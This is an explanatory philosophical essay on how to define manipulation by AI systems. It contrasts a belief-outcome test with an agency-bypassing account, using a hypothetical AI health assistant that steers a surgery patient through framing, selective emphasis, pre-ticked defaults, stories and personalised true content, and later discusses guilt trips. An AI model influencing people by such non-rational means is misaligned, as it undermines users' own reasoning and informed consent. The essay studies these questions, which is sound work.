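# Two ways to define AI manipulation: by the belief it produces or by how it treats a person's reasoning

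## What is in question when an AI changes someone's mind without lying?

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or conduct that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that is open to moral objection. Philosophers disagree about what else defines it. This disagreement used to matter mostly in medical ethics, where a patient's consent has to be her own, and in arguments about advertising and politics. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because chatbots and similar systems talk with very large numbers of people and can change what someone believes without saying anything false.

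### Kinds of influence

Influence is the broadest of the terms. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, includes both deliberate speech and the intimidating effect a very tall person may have without meaning to. Much influence is harmless. For example, a passenger who shouts to warn the driver of an accident does nothing wrong.

Rational persuasion influences people by offering relevant reasons that they can assess. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Coercion uses incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them, a description that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes from Michael Kligman and Charles Culver. Most definitions treat deception as intentionally causing a false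 belief. In *Manipulation and Deception* (2017), Cohen narrows this to convincing someone of a falsehood.

Many authors place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but other kinds of influence also fall between the two. Someone who dresses up for a job interview neither argues nor threatens, and few people would call that manipulation. A definition therefore needs another criterion.

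A person can be manipulated without being led to believe anything false, so falsehood cannot be what is in question. Suppose some teenagers want a friend to smoke and tell him, truthfully, that they will think less of him if he refuses. He knows what they want and how they are trying to get it, and he ends up with no false belief about cigarettes or about them. Peer pressure is a standard example of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that it can occur without any attempt to induce a false belief.

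A weaker kind of case, easily confused with this one, does involve a false belief. Cohen describes two neighbouring shops that charge three per cent more for payment by credit card. One posts the difference as a surcharge on cards. The other posts it as a discount for cash, and its owner correctly expects most people to conclude that his shop is cheaper. Both signs are accurate, but the second leaves people with a false belief. Cohen calls this non-deceptive manipulation because the error comes from the customers' own judgment rather than a false message. In a stricter sense, the term covers only manipulation that works without causing a false belief, as with the smokers. A rule against asserting falsehoods would not stop an AI system from doing what the shopkeeper does. Even a rule against causing false beliefs would allow what the teenagers do.

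### Which influence is manipulation, and when is it wrong?

Klenk gives the example of a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and produces the sentence "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." This raises two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. The identification question is whether the message is manipulation, and the evaluation question is whether it is wrong, given that the user may eat better afterwards.

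The question of what counts as manipulation should be kept separate from the question of whether it is wrong. Someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational argument, which few people would accept.

Most philosophers also do not think that manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one view, the manipulation still counts against what he did, even though the lives he saves outweigh it, and he should have used a less manipulative method if he had one. On another, the presumption against manipulation lapses in a case like this, so he has no moral reason to look for a less manipulative method. Cohen rejects the idea that manipulation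 as such counts against an act. He thinks that smiling to ease a conversation or picking a good moment for a request is already manipulation, and that a person who never did such things would be intolerable company. The dispute is partly about the word, since anyone who reserves "manipulation" for influence that is open to moral objection can still agree with Cohen that smiling to ease a conversation is unobjectionable.

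A good result does not settle the evaluation question either. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from going back. The friend may well be justified, but it still seems that helping her in some other way would have been better. This is hard to explain if only results matter.

### Two tests

We can test whether an influence on someone's beliefs is manipulative by looking either at the belief it produces or at how it treats the person's reasoning.

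Under the belief-outcome criterion, an influence on someone's belief is legitimate only if the person holds the resulting belief for good reasons and the belief is safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. How the person came to the belief matters only to the extent that it affects these two conditions.

On the agency-bypassing account, an influence is illegitimate if it bypasses or impairs a person's capacity to reason, even when the resulting belief is true and well supported.

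The same influence can count as manipulation under one definition but not the other. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021), Grundmann argues that shifting people's beliefs by triggering automatic habits of mind can, in the right circumstances, produce justified belief and even knowledge. In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), he adds that such influence, at least in its plainest form, bypasses reasoning altogether. If he is right, an influence could satisfy the belief-outcome criterion and still count as manipulation under the agency-bypassing account. His claim is about knowledge, though, and doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to influence people this way.

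The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a doctor reasons openly and carefully with her patient from a study that, unknown to her, is badly flawed. She has fully engaged his reasoning, but he now holds a belief that could easily be false. Her advice fails the belief-outcome criterion, yet nobody would call her a manipulator. This suggests that the criterion is best read as an answer to the evaluation question, not as a definition of manipulation. It is less clear how to read the test based on a person's reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, writers who speak of bypassing reason often don't say whether they are defining manipulation or explaining what is bad about it.

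### The surgery case

One example, varied in small ways, makes the tests easier to compare. A patient is deciding whether to have an operation, and an AI health assistant advises her. Of every 100 patients who have the operation, 90 survive and 10 die. The assistant has access to the correct figures and never states anything false. Its conduct can take five forms:

- In the reasons version, the assistant gives both figures, explains what the operation would do for her and what would probably happen without it, and answers her questions.
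- In the salience version, it supplies the same information but puts one true consideration first, say an end to her pain, and keeps coming back to it.
- In the frame version, it gives the risk in one form only: either that 90 in 100 patients survive, or that 10 in 100 die.
- In the default version, it presents a booking form with the operation already ticked, and she can untick it without any trouble.
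- In the story version, it recounts the true and moving story of a former patient who had the operation and recovered.

Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% fatality rate, although both figures describe the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a surgeon who exploits this framing effect manipulates her patient. It reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make such an influence manipulative.

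The medical facts are the same in every version, so any difference in verdict must come from what the assistant did or what happened in the patient's mind. The belief at stake is that having the operation is the better choice for her, and we can assume for now that it is true. The default version may not affect that belief, since she might leave the form as it is without forming a view. The reasons version is plainly rational persuasion. None of the versions is coercive, because she can refuse without penalty. Salience, framing, defaults and stories therefore fall between the two, where a scale from persuasion to coercion doesn't help us judge them.

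Recent papers on AI draw the line between persuasion and manipulation in different places. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, gives emotional framing as an example of manipulation because it can sway judgment by cues other than the merits of an argument. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) lists framings alongside information and arguments as means of persuasion, though it is about AI agents influencing each other rather than people.

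In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 independent experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They call this distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Their own description has this difficulty, since it depends on awareness, and the teenager whose friends want him to smoke is aware of everything that matters. Their table of AI models' manipulative capabilities includes an experiment in which conversations with a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, with a note that this is arguably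 beneficial persuasion.

### Why the choice of test matters for AI

People have long tolerated this vagueness in human advisers. It is harder to tolerate in AI, partly because a single model can reach far more people. A surgeon who always quotes survival rates affects her own patients, whereas a widely used model with the same habit affects everyone who asks it about an operation. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use ChatGPT alone at 700 million a week. They also find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, so the concern about manipulation at this scale is mostly about what could happen.

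A model can also tailor accurate content to the person. It might stress pain to one patient and time with grandchildren to another, based on what each has told it. The evidence on how much this adds to persuasion is mixed. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues survey found a gain of about 3 percentage points from personalisation, and others found little or none. But tailoring matters to the choice of test even if the gain is small. Every sentence that each patient reads may be true, so checking the conversations for errors would not detect the influence of what the model chose to stress.

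Several theories of manipulation also depend on intention. The trickery account, for instance, defines manipulation as trying to lead someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. We can ask a surgeon why she chose the survival frame, but when a program tests many versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most, it is unclear whose intention matters. The winning version may mislead users or wear them down even though nobody picked it for that reason. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty for conversational systems, which may mislead people without any identifiable human intention to do so.

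The question is unsettled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that these systems do not manipulate. One could also say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers for taking too little care. Klenk prefers to define manipulation by indifference, so that an influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the method used. He thinks this definition can apply to an AI system based on what its features are for, without claiming that the system has a mind.

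The belief-outcome criterion and the agency-bypassing account both avoid the problem, at least in the plain form above, because neither mentions what the influencer intends. To apply them to the health assistant, one needs to know what the patient ends up believing and why, or what happened to her reasoning on the way. This looks like an advantage, but these are facts about the patient, and a developer may have little more than the text of the conversation, which can be a poor guide to them. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent exchange, and one can't tell which from the words alone.

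The definition developers adopt will affect what they build. If manipulation is hidden influence, for example, disclosure is the obvious remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation, but such labels reveal the source and not the technique, so this finding only partly tests disclosure. A developer who applied the belief-outcome criterion would measure what patients believe after talking to the assistant and on what grounds, and might keep the survival frame if the results were good. One who adopted the agency-bypassing account would have to examine the framing itself, whatever patients ended up believing. Being too strict can do harm too, since Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI.

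## What makes a belief safe and properly based?

To apply the belief-outcome criterion, we check whether the patient's belief that the operation is the better choice is safe and whether she holds it for good reasons. Both conditions come from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, where they help to distinguish knowing something from merely being right about it. A belief is "safe" in this sense, which is unrelated to AI safety, if it could not easily have been false, but that idea takes some work to make precise.

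### From truth to safety

A patient believes her surgeon has a free appointment on Tuesday because she saw one on yesterday's schedule. The appointment is still free, so her belief is true. But her belief is not safe, because someone else could easily have booked the appointment overnight, and she would still have believed it was free.

Piller (2017), a critic of the idea, collects the formulations of its three best-known defenders in *Beware of Safety*. In the simplest, Ernest Sosa's, someone's belief that p is safe if she would not have held it without p being true. Sosa writes this as B(p) → p, where the arrow stands for a claim about what would have happened. On David Lewis's standard theory of such claims, we take the situations in which she believes p, find the one closest to the actual situation, and check whether p is true there. Since she does believe p, the closest situation is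 the actual one, so every true belief would count as safe. Sosa therefore looks at all the situations that could easily have arisen, which philosophers call nearby possible worlds.

Duncan Pritchard also holds fixed how the person formed the belief. In one of his versions, we consider only nearby situations in which she forms the belief the same way she actually did, and it must be true in most of these and in all of the very closest. This restriction matters because people often would have relied on a worse source if their actual one had been unavailable. In an example of Robert Nozick's, a grandmother sees for herself that her grandchild is well. Had the child been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. Because she would then have relied on their word, her mistake in that situation doesn't count against what she learned by looking.

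Timothy Williamson goes further and holds that if someone knows p on a certain basis, then anything similar she believes on a similar basis in a close situation is also true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, he means this to illuminate the structure of knowledge and doesn't offer it as part of a definition.

A lucky guess can pass a safety test that considers only the belief that p. Three tablets of 250 milligrams necessarily contain 750 milligrams in total. If the patient settled the question by tossing a coin and got it right, her guess would satisfy B(p) → p, because there is no situation in which that belief is false. One of Pritchard's definitions covers only contingent truths, meaning those that could have been otherwise, but the problem remains for contingent truths that could not easily have been different. Much of what a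 health assistant tells people is of this kind. For example, the survival rate of an operation could not easily have been different this afternoon, so a coin toss that happened to give the correct rate of "90 in 100" would pass too.

The trouble with the coin is that it would have given her a false answer just as readily. The test therefore has to cover everything the method would have led her to believe. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann defines safety in this way, and his is the definition the belief-outcome criterion needs. Someone's belief is safe if and only if it comes from a method M such that every belief M produces, in the actual situation and in the relevant nearby ones, is true. In symbols:

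Safe(p) ⇔ for all w in N and all q: B_M(q, w) → T(q, w)

Here p is the belief and M is the method that produced it. N is the set containing the actual situation and the relevant nearby ones. B_M(q, w) means that M leads the person to believe q in situation w, and T(q, w) means that q is true in w. The arrow is now an ordinary "if … then", because N limits the condition to these situations, as Sosa's arrow did. A safe belief is always true, because the condition covers the case where w is the actual situation and q is p. But a true belief can be unsafe, because M might still produce false beliefs in nearby situations.

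This standard is demanding, because one false belief in one nearby situation is enough to fail it. *Against global method safety* argues that a closely related version, which checks beliefs similar to p, is too restrictive. One of its reasons is that a method may yield both a precise belief and a rougher one about the same matter. A patient might read off a survival rate of exactly 90.3 per cent and also believe that about nine in ten survive. Only the precise belief could easily be wrong, and it seems harsh to deny that she knows the rough figure because of that.

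### What counts as the method?

The formula takes the method M as given, but how someone formed a belief can be described in many ways. Philosophers who individuate methods internally count only what goes on in the believer's mind, while those who individuate them externally also count the source she relies on or that source's surroundings.

Grundmann argues for external methods by adapting Bertrand Russell's example of a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock. In Grundmann's version, Russell's body clock brings him downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning, and he reads the time off his grandfather clock. A demon leaves the clock alone on even days of the month, but on odd days it stops the clock at exactly 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell doesn't know this, and every morning he correctly believes that it is 8:15.

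Grundmann holds that Russell knows the time on even days but not on odd days. If Grundmann is right, internal individuation gets the case wrong. It counts Russell as using the same method every morning, because the same thing happens in his mind each time he looks at the clock and believes it. That method is unsafe, because he could have looked a few minutes later on an odd day and formed a false belief, so he would not know the time on even days either. If the clock is part of the method, he uses different methods on even and odd days. On even days he relies on a working clock, which gives him true beliefs whenever he looks, and on odd days he relies on a stopped one.

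Grundmann admits in a note that this verdict is contested. One might feel that if a demon stops a man's clock every other day, the man doesn't know the time on any day. In the story, Russell's body clock is also so exact that he only ever comes down at 8:15. If he could not easily have looked at any other time, even the stopped clock would never have misled him, and his belief would be safe on odd days too, however we count methods. So the case supports external methods only if he could easily have been early or late.

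The way we judge instruments also gives us reason to individuate methods externally. We judge a blood-pressure cuff by how it performs in normal use, not by what it reads when strapped to a chair leg, and that means holding some of its surroundings fixed. Another reason is more theoretical. Some philosophers have claimed that a person can reason faultlessly from things she knows and arrive at an unsafe belief. That would be a problem for anyone who thinks that knowledge must be safe and that good deduction from knowledge yields more knowledge. *Finding Closure for Safety* (2021) argues that the problem goes away if safety is relative to methods and we individuate those methods externally.

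In the health assistant case, whether the patient's belief is safe depends heavily on how we describe her method. If her method is to believe whatever strikes her forcefully, her belief can hardly be safe, because many striking claims are false. If her method is to believe this particular assistant, the belief's safety depends on how the assistant behaves.

Even that may not settle it. In an invented example, the assistant sends the patient a vivid message about the operation, and she believes it. In 100 nearby cases where the assistant sends her a vivid message about this operation, the message is true every time. In 100 nearby cases drawn from all the topics the assistant covers, including diets, allergies and sleep, the message is true 80 times.

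Her belief is safe if her method is described as believing the assistant's vivid messages about this operation, which produces no false beliefs, but unsafe if it is described as believing the assistant's vivid messages on any topic, which produces 20 false beliefs in 100. Both descriptions are external because they include the assistant, so someone who accepts external methods still has to decide how broadly to describe them.

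The other definitions add to the uncertainty. Pritchard requires a belief to be true in most nearby situations and in all of the closest ones, so being right in 80 cases out of 100 might be enough if none of the 20 errors occurs in the closest situations. Williamson counts only beliefs similar to the one in question, so the errors about diets might not count even if we describe the method broadly.

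Picking whichever description of the method gives the answer one wants would be too easy. "Believing this assistant's true messages" has a perfect record whatever the assistant does, and if it counted as a method, safety would require no more than truth. It seems better to ask why the record on the operation is perfect. If the assistant consults a surgical register before it writes about operations and relies on memory for everything else, the patient's belief does arise in a special way, much as reading a working clock differs from reading a stopped one. But if the same process writes all the messages and is no better suited to surgery than to allergies, the narrow description seems chosen just to make the belief count as safe.

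A developer would also have to estimate these numbers, because nobody can list all the nearby cases. Safety in the strict sense allows no errors in those cases, but even if a random sample of 100 messages contained none, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### Having a reason and believing for it

Many epistemologists doubt that safety is enough for knowledge, because they think the believer must also deserve credit for having a true belief. Grundmann thinks safety is enough, and his argument that people can gain knowledge from nudges depends on this. The belief-outcome criterion is closer to the doubters' view to the extent that it adds a condition about reasons.

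A patient might read and understand a leaflet that gives good grounds for the operation, but believe that the operation is better because the assistant has a soothing voice. Philosophers say that her belief is not based on the good reasons she has, because they are not why she believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. Basing is generally thought necessary for a justified belief but not sufficient, because someone can also base a belief on a bad reason.

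Most accounts of basing are causal, meaning that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way, either by producing it or by sustaining it. The difference between producing and sustaining matters when people forget their reasons. Most of us believe that tigers are native to Asia and have no idea where we learned it. If a reason only has to produce the belief, ours may still be based on whatever first convinced us. If a reason has to sustain the belief, we need some other reason now, such as the fact that our memory for such things is usually good. The same applies to a patient who worked carefully through the figures in March and has forgotten them by the operation in June.

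The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define because a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Something similar could happen if the assistant told a patient that 90 in 100 survive, she panicked at the thought of the other ten, and in her panic she agreed to whatever it proposed next. The survival rate would then have caused her belief without being her evidence for it.

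Several philosophers have tried to repair the causal account. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which rules out the man's belief about Sylvia because the pain comes in between. But this also means that if the patient infers from the survival rate that the risk is acceptable, and from this that the operation is better, her conclusion is not based on the survival rate, though McCain can still say that it depends on it. He also requires that the reasons, taken together, be enough to sustain the belief if its other direct causes were removed. So if the figures and a moving story convinced the patient only in combination, she has based her belief on both, and anyone applying the criterion must decide whether such a mixture counts as good reasons.

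John Turri proposes instead that a reason is a basis when its causing the belief manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. This handles the tea example. But a readiness to believe whatever is vivid looks like a habit too, so on this account a vivid image might be a genuine basis, and we could object only that it is a bad one. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ru Ye argues that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. The panicking patient fails this condition, since her agreement did not come from thinking that the survival rate supported what the assistant proposed.

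Counterfactual accounts also count reasons that would have caused the belief under other conditions. They grew out of a case described by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's fortune-telling cards convince him that his client is innocent of one of eight murders. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. His horror at the crimes keeps the argument from persuading him, and only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thinks that the argument nevertheless gives him knowledge. Alvin Goldman finds this plainly wrong if the cards alone determine what the lawyer believes. Marshall Swain sides with Lehrer. He proposes, roughly, that a belief can also be based on a reason that did not cause it, if that reason would have caused it had the actual cause been missing and the person still held the belief.

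Swain's account seems too broad. Joseph Tolliver gives the counterexample of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time the pendulum takes to swing back and forth. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. But if she hadn't measured the length, she could have worked it out from the period, so Swain seems committed to saying that her belief about the length is also based on her belief about the period. This breadth would also help a manipulator. A patient moved only by the assistant's soothing voice might count as basing her belief on the leaflet, because the leaflet would have convinced her without the voice.

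*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes another account, on which someone bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. One could test this by telling the patient that the leaflet had misprinted its figures and seeing whether her view of the operation changes. If it does, she probably based her view at least partly on the figures. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have based her view on both the figures and another good reason, either of which would have been enough.

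Asking the patient why she holds a belief may not reveal what it is based on. Doxastic accounts of basing come close to relying on her answer, since they require that a person regard the reason as a good one, and some treat this as sufficient. The standard counterexample is a cult member who accepts his leader's claim that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It doesn't follow that his belief that it is raining is now based on his belief in God. The problem is a practical one with AI systems, because an assistant that wins a patient over with its tone can also give her excellent reasons to recite afterwards, and she may sincerely think that they persuaded her.

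None of these accounts is generally accepted. Blake-Turner reports that causal theories remain popular despite the problem of deviant chains, and that their defenders have begun to appeal to dispositions to solve it. A causal account seems the natural choice for the belief-outcome criterion, because the criterion is meant to identify what actually moved the patient, not just what could have.

Even on a strict reading, the criterion allows quite a lot of hidden influence. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a hypothetical bar that flashes its customers subliminal messages saying it sells hot pretzels. They come to believe it without knowing why. If a customer responds reliably to such messages, we might say he knows about the pretzels, and if knowledge has to rest on a reason, he has a reason he is unaware of. His belief could well be safe too, provided the bar flashes the messages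 only when it has pretzels. His belief might then meet both parts of the criterion, even though subliminal messages clearly bypass his reasoning.

### Objections

Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe. In Christoph Kelp's version of the clock story, a demon wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 and would freeze the clock at that time if Russell came down a little early or late. Russell happens to come down at 8:22, so the demon does nothing and Russell reads the time off a working clock. Kelp thinks that Russell knows the time, although he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can reply that Russell's method was reading a working clock, so cases where the clock is frozen involve a different method and don't count, but this reply works only if methods are external.

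Another reply does not depend on the nature of methods. Because the belief-outcome criterion is a standard for influencing people, it can reasonably require more than knowledge. Suppose the assistant gives a patient the right survival rate only because it replaced an outdated file five minutes before she asked. She may know the rate, but we would still want the developer to fix how the assistant's files are updated.

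The problem of choosing the method is more serious. Critics argue that every general rule for picking out methods runs into counterexamples, and Grundmann concedes that external individuation does not show that a particular source belongs to the method. Williamson's response, as Piller reports it, is that we cannot judge whether a belief is safe without already having some grasp of whether it is knowledge. *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) likewise observes that Williamson uses "reliability" and "similarity" as technical terms tied to our understanding of knowledge. This may be fine for a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't help someone who hoped to use safety to decide a disputed case of influence. Before testing, a developer could at least state which topics and users count, so that nobody can redefine the method to suit the results. That would make the test fair, but it wouldn't show that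 the developer had chosen the right method.

Piller's own objection is that safe belief is not what we want when we want the truth. Someone who wants comfortable shoes looks for shoes that fit her feet, and does not pick a size and hope her feet will match it. Similarly, someone who wants the truth wants her beliefs to fit the world, whatever the world is like. She need not want any particular belief to be true. If she thinks peace talks will fail, she can care about the truth and still hope she is wrong. In Piller's view, what matters is being safe from error, which means being able to get the right answer, whichever it is.

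This is a stronger objection to B(p) → p than to the broader definition, which covers whatever the method leads someone to believe. But part of it applies to both. Suppose an assistant at a clinic recommends the operation to everyone, and every patient who might easily have asked would benefit from it. The beliefs it produces are true in all the nearby situations, so they are safe. Yet it would recommend the operation just as strongly to someone the surgery would kill. Piller could fairly say that a patient who relies on it is not protected from error at all. The patient's belief meets the safety requirement, though it might fail the requirement of good reasons if the patient has only the recommendation to go on.

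A last objection is that a belief is safe only if it is true, and whether an operation is the better choice depends partly on how much weight to give pain, risk and time with one's family. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues against such objective standards for AI. Applying them requires controversial judgments about which beliefs are rational and what is good for people, and in practice would mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. He adds that an objective standard could even allow a system to deceive people, for example by hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that they keep the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

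One reply is to divide the patient's belief into parts. Whether 90 in 100 survive and whether the operation usually ends the pain are questions of fact, so the criterion can apply to those while she decides how much they matter. Another is to take "better for her" to mean better by her own values, which makes it a fact about her that the assistant can get right or wrong. Both replies seem reasonable for surgery, where the facts are fairly clear and the values are hers. They help less with politics, where people influence one another's values as much as their view of the facts. The vaccine example is a weaker objection to the belief-outcome criterion than to a test of truth alone, because someone who has seen only one side of the evidence may not hold her belief for good reasons.

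### Other tests that look at the result

Robert Noggle also defines manipulation by the state of mind that an influence is meant to produce. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he argues that people try to live up to ideals for their beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. He describes the manipulator as adjusting the victim's psychological levers. On this version of the trickery account, false beliefs and unsuitable emotions fall short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attention also falls short if a person dwells too much on something that matters less to her choice.

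This is broader than the belief-outcome criterion because it also covers attention and emotion. If the assistant keeps returning to the patient's pain until she can think of little else, her attention may fall short of its ideal even though her belief is safe and she holds it for good reasons. It is also narrower, because the ideal for belief is only truth, which a lucky guess meets.

Noggle also judges the attempt by the manipulator's own standards, so it is manipulative only if the manipulator sees the resulting belief or emotion as less than ideal for the victim. A quack who sincerely believes in his remedy is therefore not manipulating anyone when he passes his belief on. This test is hard to apply to a system that may have no view of what is ideal for anybody.

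Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals in ways that are typically not in her interest, or probably not in her interest in the circumstances. This definition doesn't depend on what the influencer thinks. Because of the condition about interests, Barnhill might not call it manipulation if the assistant exaggerated the benefits of exercise and the patient became fitter, provided that errors of this sort usually do people good. It would still count as manipulation under the belief-outcome criterion, because the belief is false.

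Accounts of this kind have trouble classifying peer pressure as manipulation. The teenager whose friends want him to smoke has no false belief, and his worry about their opinion may suit the situation. The belief-outcome criterion also misses this case, because it applies only to beliefs and there is nothing wrong with his.

Tarsney also focuses on results, but his standard is the person's own judgment under better conditions rather than truth. He calls someone's conditions semi-ideal with respect to a question if she has been given all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think, given the question's difficulty. He does not assume that she draws the right conclusions or even that she reasons well, because he wants conditions that we could actually put people in, or come close to putting them in, to see what they believe.

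A statement is deceptive, in his sense, if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Suppose the patient thinks the operation is 60 per cent likely to end her pain, and would say 70 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. A message that lowers her estimate to 50 is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 90, because either leaves her 20 points away from 70 instead of 10. This is true even if the message contains no falsehood and nobody intends the effect.

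The word "endorse" matters because Tarsney asks what a fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to do, rather than what she would do with full information. A fully informed patient would have no use for a second opinion, but she might well think that her less informed self should get one. An assistant that talked the actual patient out of the second opinion could therefore still count as manipulative.

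Tarsney's test differs considerably from the belief-outcome criterion. If the best published study of the operation is badly flawed, a patient might study everything available and endorse a false belief. An assistant that led her to that belief would not be deceptive by Tarsney's test, though the belief would be neither true nor safe. Tarsney also does not assume that people reason well, so someone might reject a medical fact even after seeing all the evidence. A vivid message that led her to accept the fact would count as deceptive if messages like it tended to have that effect on her. Tarsney accepts a drawback of this sort to keep AI systems from deciding what people ought to think.

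He also leaves out basing. Others define manipulation partly by whether it bypasses deliberation. He objects that an assistant might do that simply by being so trustworthy that people take its advice without thinking. For him, it is enough that people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. The patient who agreed to the operation because of a soothing voice could pass his test, as long as she would have endorsed her belief after reading everything and thinking it over.

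## What does it mean to bypass or subvert someone's reasoning?

Unlike Tarsney's test, the agency-bypassing account defines manipulation by what happens to a person's reasoning. Bypassing her reasoning means influencing her without engaging it, while subverting it means engaging it in a way that makes it work worse.

Philosophers have interpreted "bypass" and "subvert" in several ways, and the meaning of both words depends heavily on what reasoning includes. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, lists four abilities: revising one's beliefs in line with logic, weighing options by one's own beliefs and values, adjusting those beliefs and values to new information, and acting on one's judgment about what one has most reason to do. The fourth is easy to overlook, but someone can judge well and still not do what she thinks best.

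### Influence that skips deliberation

On the most literal reading of "bypass," manipulation produces a choice or belief with no input from deliberation. Suppose a film contains frames, too brief to notice, urging the audience to drink Coke, and people then buy it without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clear case of manipulation, though it adds that real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker than its reputation suggests. Gorin cites a more extreme case from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder.

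Very little ordinary manipulation looks like this. In one of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The voters infer that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him. His plan depends on their drawing that inference, so he hasn't bypassed their reasoning. Similarly, people read and understand what a chatbot writes, so most of its influence involves at least some thinking. A developer who adopted the literal reading would therefore find almost nothing to object to.

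### Hidden influence

A less demanding reading requires only that the person not notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the best-known version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

This fits framing well, since a patient who hears only the survival rate of an operation may not know that the death rate would have affected her differently. It also suggests why such influence is objectionable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that people cannot consent to an influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it when it is unwelcome.

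However, the definition has to specify what must be hidden. Klenk points out that it could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If it is how the message was produced, any unlabeled AI-generated text would be manipulative, even a correct answer to a question about dosage. If it is the mechanism, the definition covers far too much, since many of our decisions arise from processes we are unaware of, and these often seem legitimate.

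Some manipulation is also open. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants or how he hopes to get it, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is happening. Klenk adds the "roach motel", a service so tedious to cancel that people give up. They usually know full well what the company is doing to them.

Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad, for example, says that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. Many swindlers do this, but the nagging teenager doesn't. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intention, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on that either.

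In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) mention another reply, which is to classify open guilt trips and pressure as coercion. Carroll and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. But coercion is normally very hard to resist, and parents often refuse to buy phones despite such pressure.

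Klenk also worries about the practical consequences of a definition that requires manipulation to be hidden. Exposing manipulation would be enough to end it, and preventing it would be partly the job of the people it targets. A company could add a notice saying that its assistant may use guilt to encourage exercise, and the guilt trips would no longer count as manipulation.

### Any influence other than reasons

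Joseph Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but perverts the way she reaches decisions. This suggests a third reading, on which manipulation brings non-rational influences into deliberation, whether or not the person notices them. This reading easily explains why guilt trips are manipulative. If a chatbot makes someone feel guilty until she donates to a charity, the guilt sways her deliberation without giving her a better reason to donate.

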